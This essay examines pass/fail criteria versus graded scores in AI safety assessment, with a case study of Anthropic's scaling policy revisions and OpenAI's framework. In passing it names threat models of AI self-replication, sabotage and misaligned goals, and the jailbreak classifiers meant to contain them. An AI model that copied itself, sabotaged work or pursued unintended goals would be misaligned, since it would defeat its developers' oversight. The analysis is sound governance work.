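# Yes/No Checklists and Graded Maturity Scores for Judging Whether an AI System Is Safe to Deploy

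## What yes/no criteria and graded scores each measure

Before an AI system is released, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough, such as the company that built it, an outside auditor or a government agency. Evaluators commonly use either a yes/no checklist or a graded maturity score to turn the evidence (test results, security reviews, records of how the company works) into a judgement.

A yes/no criterion is a requirement that an assessor can judge only as met or not met, such as whether the company has tested the model for help with biological weapons. Some yes/no criteria are must-pass items, which means that failing one blocks the release regardless of the other results. A graded scale has several ordered steps, such as the letters A to F, a percentage, or levels 1 to 5. When the steps describe how developed an organisation's processes are, they are called maturity levels. A maturity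 level does not measure how safe any given product is, since a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model.

Yes/no criteria and graded scores are closely related, because most yes/no criteria set a threshold on a quantity that varies by degree. If "resists misuse" means that a model refuses at least 99% of a set of harmful requests, a model that refuses 98.9% gets a no. AI developers rely on such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They run capability evaluations to test what a model can do and whether it has reached a threshold, and they make if-then commitments to have stated safeguards in place once it has.

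### Reminding, deciding and comparing

Much of the confusion about checklists comes from treating their three purposes as one. One purpose is to prompt action, as a pilot's pre-flight checklist does. If the flaps are in the wrong position, the pilot moves them and ticks the box. The finished checklist looks the same as it does on any other day, so people learn little from reading it afterwards.

A release gate has to sort systems correctly on either side of one threshold, so its precision matters only near that threshold. Comparing organisations, or showing one of them where it lags, requires distinctions across the whole range of performance. A yes/no item that every company passes is useless for ranking companies, though it may be an excellent gate.

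Evidence that an instrument does one of these jobs well does not carry over to the others. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing health professionals, Cook and Hatala (2016) argue that validity belongs to an interpretation or a decision, not to the instrument. Their example is the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often raised when there is no cancer and this leads to needless biopsies, but the test remains useful for following patients after treatment. Cook and Hatala also work through a checklist for lumbar puncture, the insertion of a needle into the lower spine. They judge the evidence good enough for deciding whether a trainee may try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not for certifying a specialist to work alone. By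 the same reasoning, a checklist that saves lives as a reminder might be a poor audit form.

### What counts as a good judgement

Predictive validity is how well a judgement made now matches outcomes observed later. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It is the property that matters most for a safety decision, but few people measure it, even where outcomes are easy to observe. In a review of 417 studies of simulation-based tests for health workers, Cook and his colleagues found that 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence relating scores to anything else. Only 128 compared scores with a separate measure. Showing that experts outscore novices proves little, because a suturing test that measured only sterile technique would also separate surgeons from students.

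Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent judges agree when they assess the same thing. Raw percentages overstate it because judges can agree by chance. For example, two judges who each pass 95% of cases at random will agree about 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. High reliability does not establish predictive validity, because judges can agree and all be wrong, but judges who often disagree cannot all be predicting the outcome well.

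Gaming means improving the recorded result without improving the safety it is meant to reflect. Yes/no criteria and graded scores can be gamed in different ways. A single pass/fail threshold rewards moving a case from just below the threshold to just above it, but doesn't reward progress elsewhere. An averaged score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so it rewards collecting the easiest points first. How much gaming occurs depends on the consequences attached to the result.

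### What a cut throws away

Suppose a graded safety score correlates at 0.50 with some later outcome, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Now replace the score with a simple "above the median" or "below the median". The correlation drops to 0.40. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the factor by which any such cut multiplies the correlation:

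$$d = \frac{h}{\sqrt{pq}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the shares of cases above and below the cut, and $h$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. At the median, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5 and $h$ is 0.399, so $d$ is 0.798. Cutting at the median therefore weakens a test of whether the relation exists about as much as discarding 36% of the sample.

Four systems, A to D, might rank from least to most safe, with B just below the median and C just above it. A cut at the median treats A and B as equal, and C and D as equal, but B and C as different, even though B and C are the most alike.

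The same formula appears in *Artificial Dichotomization*, a chapter of an online statistics text. Under this formula, the loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. If only 5% of cases pass, $h$ is 0.103 and $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}$ is 0.218, which gives a factor of 0.47 and reduces the correlation of 0.50 to about 0.24. The formula is symmetrical, so a gate that 95% of systems pass causes the same loss.

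Safety outcomes are often yes/no as well, such as whether an accident happened. When both the score and the outcome are split at the median, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.33 under MacCallum and colleagues' formula. With a fully graded score, splitting only the outcome lowers it to 0.40, so splitting the score accounts for the other 0.07 of the loss.

These numbers overstate how much yes/no criteria lose for deployment decisions. A correlation reflects distinctions along the whole scale, including the one between a terrible system and a bad one, but a deployment decision doesn't need that one because nobody would release either system. The formula also assumes a quantity that varies continuously, and some safety facts don't. For example, a company either has or has not removed a departed employee's access to a model's weights, so a yes/no criterion loses no information. MacCallum and colleagues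 consider splitting a continuous scale in two "rarely defensible" in psychological research, but they allow that it could be justified if the discarded information is mostly error or if discarding it brings a benefit that outweighs the loss.

Measuring the wrong property can lose far more information than reducing a graded score to yes or no. For *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini models to prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of truth. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and, separately, from 1 to 5 for refusal. Keough then reduced the refusal score to "refused" or "complied". That verdict explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores, and he attributes the unexplained variance to pass/fail evaluation. But he also reports that nothing computed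 from the full refusal scale could explain more than 35%, so reducing it to two categories lost at most six percentage points. The rest of the gap arose because refusal and sycophancy are different things. On a quarter to a third of its votes, the judge marked the prompt as asking for nothing harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. The study is thin evidence in other respects (the main judge was one of the models under test, and the five human raters who checked it were the author, three relatives and one other person from his circle), but this calculation needs only the judge's scores.

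### Steps that judges cannot tell apart

*The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) simulated pairs of raters using scales of 2 to 100 steps. Reliability was always lowest with two steps. It rose sharply with a third, kept rising steadily up to about seven, and then barely changed. In one typical condition, it was 0.54 with seven steps and 0.59 with a hundred.

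The simulation is weak because it fixed how often the two raters gave exactly the same answer, at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%, regardless of the number of steps. Matching 60% of the time is only slightly better than chance on a two-step scale but far better than chance on a hundred-step scale. Real judges agree less often when they have more options, and the main question is how much less, which the simulation doesn't model.

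*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) judges long research reports by AI agents against 2,593 criteria written by human experts. When the possible verdicts were "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", agreement between human annotators and AI judges was 0.53 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. With only met or not met, it was 0.72 to 0.76. Part of that gain is automatic, because the two-way verdicts counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two. Still, the middle option added little, since the three AI agents tested ranked in the same order either way.

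Finer scales do better where people rate themselves. In *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), 3,434 junior high school students reported their career interests in ten formats, from five points to a continuous line. The gains slowed after seven or eight options, although the 101-point scale and the line still scored highest. But students know their own interests better than an outside assessor knows a company's security, and the study measured reliability as the precision of each student's answers, with no second judge involved. Even self-ratings can have too many steps. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that respondents could not reliably distinguish the low and middle options of a seven-point scale, and recommended cutting it to five or six points.

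A scale's range can also change how people use it. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six AI models to rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Humans and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so anyone who would give 7 out of 10 could also give 3.5 out of 5, and the study doesn't directly compare yes/no criteria with graded scores. The result does suggest that equivalent scores on different scales, such as 7 out of 10 and 3.5 out of 5, may not express the same opinion.

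Having two assessors score the same evidence separately is an easy way to find out how many steps on a safety assessment's scale they can reliably distinguish. If one assessor's 3 is regularly the other's 4, the scale has fewer usable steps than labels, and merging those two scores discards mostly noise, which is the first of the two justifications MacCallum and colleagues allow.

### Averages and must-pass rules

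Most assessments contain many items, and the rule for combining them can matter more than whether each item is yes/no or graded. For example, two systems might be scored from 0 to 5 on five safety criteria. If one scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 and the other scores 4 on all five, both average 4. But if the zero means that anyone can download the model's weights, the two systems are not equally safe. Requiring a minimum score on each item would distinguish them, while averaging does not.

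Giving important items more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In ResearchRubrics, mandatory criteria carry the largest weights but still go into one total. Sharma and colleagues warn that an overall score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. Averaging also treats the steps on a scale as equally far apart. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* surveyed 120 medical examiners and found that they do not see the steps as equal, although correcting for this raised the exam's overall pass mark by only about one percentage point.

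Must-pass rules have the opposite fault of rejecting safe systems. Suppose there are ten must-pass items and assessors judge each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A system that is safe on all ten then has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of passing, so about four in ten safe systems fail because of assessor errors. But a system with one defect passes only about 3% of the time, because the assessors have to miss the defect and judge the other nine items correctly.

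Retesting undoes much of this. If a developer may try each item three times and keep the best result, nearly every safe system passes, but so do about one in seven defective systems. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, calculated the same effect for exams at Heidelberg's medical school, where students had to pass two written papers and a practical test separately and could retake each twice. Assuming nobody learns anything between attempts, only about half of the unqualified students would eventually fail.

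Their other, less intuitive result is that the combined pass/fail decision matched the students' true competence with a κ of only 0.49, even though each of the three exams had a respectable reliability above 0.75. Only seven of the 147 students failed any exam. When failures are that rare, a few mistakes near the pass mark are enough to lower κ sharply, however well the exams rank everyone else. A safety gate that almost every system passes has the same problem.

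Testing specialists call the averaged rule compensatory and the must-pass rule conjunctive. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (2025) notes that the compensatory rule tends to be more reliable, but that health care educators often insist that students pass every part. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) examines a year of clinical tests from a dental licensing exam. Candidates needed a minimum total and also failed outright for certain critical errors, such as leaving decay in a tooth. Excluding root canal work, where every error counted as critical, candidates failed 31 of 711 procedures. In 22 of those, the total was high enough to pass under an averaged rule, but a critical error failed the candidate. However, a second examiner confirmed only 40%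 of the 280 critical errors recorded across all four tests. The exam guarded against such disagreement by counting an error only if at least two examiners saw it, a safeguard that is missing when a must-pass item rests on one assessor's opinion.

### Who sets the cut, and when

Even with a graded score, someone must make a yes/no decision about whether to release a model that earns, say, 73 out of 100. A staged release, first to a few hundred testers and then to the public, requires that decision at each stage. The people who write a yes/no criterion set the threshold when they write it, while a graded score needs someone to set the threshold later or announce it separately.

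No calculation can settle where to set a pass mark. Möltner and colleagues distinguish the level of competence required from the mark that counts as a pass on a particular test. Someone slightly above the required level can still miss the pass mark through bad luck. Raising the pass mark lets fewer unqualified people through but fails more qualified ones, and the choice between those errors depends on how bad each would be. A training text on setting pass marks, *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods 1* (2025), quotes one specialist's view that a right answer does not exist, "except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment". It then gives a definition based on the legal idea of due process, in which a pass mark is defensible if people reached it by properly following a set of rational rules laid down beforehand.

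It therefore matters when the company sets the threshold. If it does so before testing, it cannot easily move the threshold later without being noticed, but it has to choose when it knows least about the model and the risk. If it waits for the score, it can use everything it has learned, but it can also set the threshold just below the model's 73 and find reasons to call that the right level.

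## Anthropic's if-then commitments and their revision in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was one of the first safety frameworks and consisted of if-then commitments, backed by a promise to stop until the required safeguards were in place. The company has revised it eight times. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to stop and explained why, so the case shows in unusual detail what happens to a must-pass rule when meeting it becomes very burdensome.

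### The four steps of the 2023 policy

Anthropic first named the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. The main one was the ability to "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", as Holden Karnofsky quotes it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Anthropic chose biological weapons as the first area for testing. A separate threshold covered models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

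The policy required staff to repeat the capability evaluations every three months. The tests had to give early warning, with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in software efficiency.

Each threshold then corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 applied to the models of the day. ASL-3 required strong measures against misuse and enough security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

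The last step was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Although the levels were numbered, each was a set of requirements that a company had to meet in full, not a score on a graded scale. Excellent security could not make up for weak protection against misuse, and a company that met most of the ASL-3 requirements had not reached ASL-3.

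### The argument for tripwires

Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea in 2023. His Carnegie paper works through one commitment in detail. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Roughly, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the model gives them a better than 10% chance of success. A company with such a model may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can't meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

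Part of the commitment's appeal was political, because people who expected such models very soon and people who doubted they would ever exist could both support it. The doubters would expect it to require little beyond the testing. It also gave test designers a definite question. A company could estimate when it would reach the tripwire and plan the staff and budget it needed by then. If only well-protected models could be sold, companies would have to compete on protection. Karnofsky hoped that governments would later write the commitments that had proved practical into law.

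The difficulty was in the tests. The ideal experiment would compare novices trying to build a real weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody can run it. A harmless laboratory imitation comes close but is expensive and slow, so most evaluators used quick tests, such as questions about biology, that were easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon, but one that passes may not be much help either, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. The quick tests therefore stopped being informative once models began to pass them.

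Karnofsky conceded that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model had crossed a tripwire, and he did not expect voluntary commitments alone to keep risks low. He also acknowledged that careful companies might fall behind careless ones, and suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model.

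### Revisions before the first threshold

In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Another set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold margin, which the company didn't know how to predict with confidence. The fourth was a change of test that may have required changing the policy. Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk.

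A yes/no list counts the three-day delay and the weak tests as one breach each, although only the weak tests could have hidden a dangerous capability. The fixed requirements did, however, make both shortfalls visible.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It also turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing but no longer triggered safeguards automatically. Anthropic gave practical reasons, for example that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, but these changes also made the policy easier to satisfy. The same version made the policy more demanding in another way, because Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold instead of running a pre-set list of tests.

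### ASL-3 and the "zone of ambiguity"

The new burden of proof mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it decided that it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk from its newest models was low. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high.

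The rule worked as a release gate because it covered the case Anthropic faced, in which it didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic later judged that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost.

It is much harder to establish whether the precaution was necessary, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model was never dangerous. A safeguard that passed once can also stop working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's interpretation of the company's document, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk for that period.

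The security half of ASL-3 is also less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but changed which attackers ASL-3 security had to withstand. Earlier, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) makes more likely than a theft does, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but the company changed a mandatory requirement in the same month that it had to meet it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work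 on the policy, recalls that staff disagreed about what the earlier requirement had been. Some thought ASL-3 had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

### What a trial with novices could settle

To go beyond quick tests, Anthropic supported a long trial in a working biology laboratory. The trial was much like the harmless imitation in Karnofsky's paper. In February 2026, the company reported that the results of such work were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before the studies finish.

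A trial of this kind appeared that same month. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

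The main measure recorded, yes or no, whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds. A standard 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 1% to 13%. So even if these had been the real weapons tasks, the result could not have shown whether the models were above or below Karnofsky's 10% line.

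Graded measures showed more signs that AI helped. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they modelled how far each person progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In a pooled analysis, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But the pattern is what one would expect from MacCallum and colleagues' formula when only about one person in twenty passes.

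Even with better measurement, someone would still have had to decide whether a 1.4-fold increase is too much. The trial also tested separate skills, not a complete project, and used models from mid-2025.

It is unclear whether this is the trial that Anthropic supported. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found. However, they may well be different studies, because Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February, and Karnofsky wrote six days later that the results of the trial he had in mind were still to come.

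### Version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 the same day, 24 February. It attributed the revision to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the demands of the higher safety levels. As an example of those demands, it cited RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research institute, describes that standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected easy-to-meet definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 because they would undermine the intent of the policy.

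Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, therefore keeps the thresholds but lists two responses to each in separate columns, one for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and one for what it recommends the whole industry do. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

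The recommendations also differ in form from the old safety levels. ASL-3 set out particular protections, but a developer should now make "a strong argument" that, for example, its models won't carry out sabotage that leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for capabilities that nobody has seen yet. But assessors can disagree far more easily about whether an argument is strong than about whether a control exists, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

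The revised policy relies mostly on two new documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it thinks proceeding is justified.

Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its goals. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. It would judge success by writing a report comparing the two. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. This goal was substantive and involved a measurable comparison, but others were easier to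 complete. In April, Anthropic had marked as complete a goal that only required launching some ambitious security research projects, which it then replaced with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Since Anthropic picks its goals partly because it thinks it can achieve them, a high completion rate is weak evidence that its safeguards are sufficient.

The policy still contains binding rules. The table shows the main ones in version 3.4 and who decides when each applies.

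| Condition | What Anthropic must do | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months have passed | Publish a Risk Report | Nobody; the calendar is enough |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has analysed | Publish an analysis of that model's risks | Anthropic |
| A model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Anthropic |
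| A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | Obtain a full external review | Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| The Trust asks for an external review | Obtain one, public or private | The Trust |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Anthropic |
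| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does | Anthropic |

The Trust is a body of outside trustees Anthropic set up to help hold it to its mission. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automating AI research. The company must also keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, let staff report breaches anonymously and show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must commission an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the outcome was safe. It also says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

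Most of these rules require Anthropic to publish something. Only the last two in the table can require it to hold back a model, and both depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic says it will often lack.

### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a partly favourable account of the old policy. He believes it made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons. The classifiers used for this affected many departments, each with its own priorities, and slowed down or blocked some legitimate customers. A publicly stated requirement, with a named officer responsible for it, got busy people to cooperate on work they might otherwise have put off.

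The higher safety levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without a pause, or something close to one, that could last for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led anyone to make an unreasonable call. He concludes that a public target works when it is ambitious and achievable, but distorts judgement when it is out of reach.

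This is rare first-hand testimony about the temptation to game a yes/no threshold, but it comes from someone defending his own redesign, and he gives no example of a judgement that the pressure changed. Anthropic's public statements from that month show how much room there was for pressure to influence such judgements. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

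Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public version after the review. Dropping the automatic stop had therefore not removed the problem of a company judging itself favourably, although in this case an outside reviewer was able to object in public.

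The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the second report, from August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says the company several times concedes versions of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also points out that the Trust had the power to request an external review and had not used it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, on eight claims. It rates one kind of misalignment "very unlikely", for instance, and Anthropic "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it did occur. These verbal grades can express doubts that a yes or no would hide, but nobody can multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" and check whether the result is "low". Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from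 "very low" to "low", and the policy doesn't automatically require any action after such a change.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, raised a more basic objection in November, when they criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A better-designed assessment wouldn't answer that criticism if the company carries on regardless. GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, which was one of Karnofsky's hopes in 2024.

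### The thresholds in autumn 2026

Anthropic's later judgements on biology followed the earlier pattern. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the threshold for helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

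The threshold for automated AI research caused more trouble. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects to see AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about eighty-one-fold.

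Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice within five months of publishing version 3.0. In April it specified that capabilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it ruled out cases where AI speeds up research dramatically but overall progress stays constant or slows because of other constraints. There are good arguments for both changes, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. But both made the threshold harder to cross at a time when the company was getting closer to it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

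In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then examined extensive internal data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The company and METR thus agreed on the graded question of how large the risk was but differed on the yes/no question of whether the threshold had been crossed, as one would expect when the true value is near the threshold.

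Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate estimate by METR that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline is not identical to the one in Anthropic's policy, but the estimate is close to the policy's threshold of 2, which falls well inside the range. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

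Days later, on 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a filing for its public share sale that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The question of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold therefore had two defensible answers in the same week.

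### The threshold, the safeguards or the judge

The yes/no form is partly to blame. A verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" hides how close the call was, while an estimate of 1.3 to 3 times shows it. Yet the same form had still worked under similar uncertainty in May 2025, because by then Anthropic had to act unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince governments and rival companies to act, but a precautionary yes, which amounted to "we can't rule it out", turned out to be a weak argument for that.

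Unreachable safeguards explain more of the revision than the yes/no design or Anthropic's role as its own judge, since both were the same for ASL-3 and the higher levels. Anthropic put safeguards in place when they were feasible, but when they looked impossible without a long pause, it rewrote the rule before any model had officially triggered it. The comparison is imperfect because the political climate had also changed and the evaluations had become harder to interpret. Still, it supports Karnofsky's view that the size of the penalty for answering yes affects a company's willingness to do so.

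The November declaration seems to support the same conclusion. Anthropic answered yes nine months after that answer had stopped requiring a pause, and it based the answer on models it had not yet built. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to disclose its risks. Either the findings or the share sale could have led it to make the same statement under the old policy.

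Self-assessment made both problems worse. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it could change the wording as it approached a threshold, as it did with ASL-3 security and automated research. Both of METR's reviews were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own reports, but two reviews by one organisation are limited evidence, and METR had helped to develop this kind of policy. An outside judge would have taken the decision away from people whose employer stood to lose by it, but would not have made protection against the most capable states more feasible. A company facing the same impossible requirement would still have had a reason to abandon the policy.

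Anthropic did eventually stop in part, though no rule clearly required it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

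Karnofsky had doubted that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The six-week delay does little to disprove this, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary and as a demonstration of the laws he wants. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but sets no general condition for starting or ending one. An outsider therefore could not have used the policy to predict this delay and can't use it to judge whether January is too soon to end it.

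## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI set and changed their thresholds

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy appeared. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and xAI released a draft framework in February 2025. All three companies rely on thresholds, but they disagree about how many levels a framework needs, and OpenAI changed the number in its own framework within sixteen months.

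### Why OpenAI dropped two of its four levels

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document". Staff rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. The model's overall rating was the worst of the four. OpenAI would release only models rated Medium or below, and would keep developing only those rated High or below. Both limits applied to the risk remaining after safeguards.

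The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has only two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI explained that each remaining threshold maps to specific commitments. The dropped levels, Low and Medium, did not, because the old rule let OpenAI release a model with either rating.

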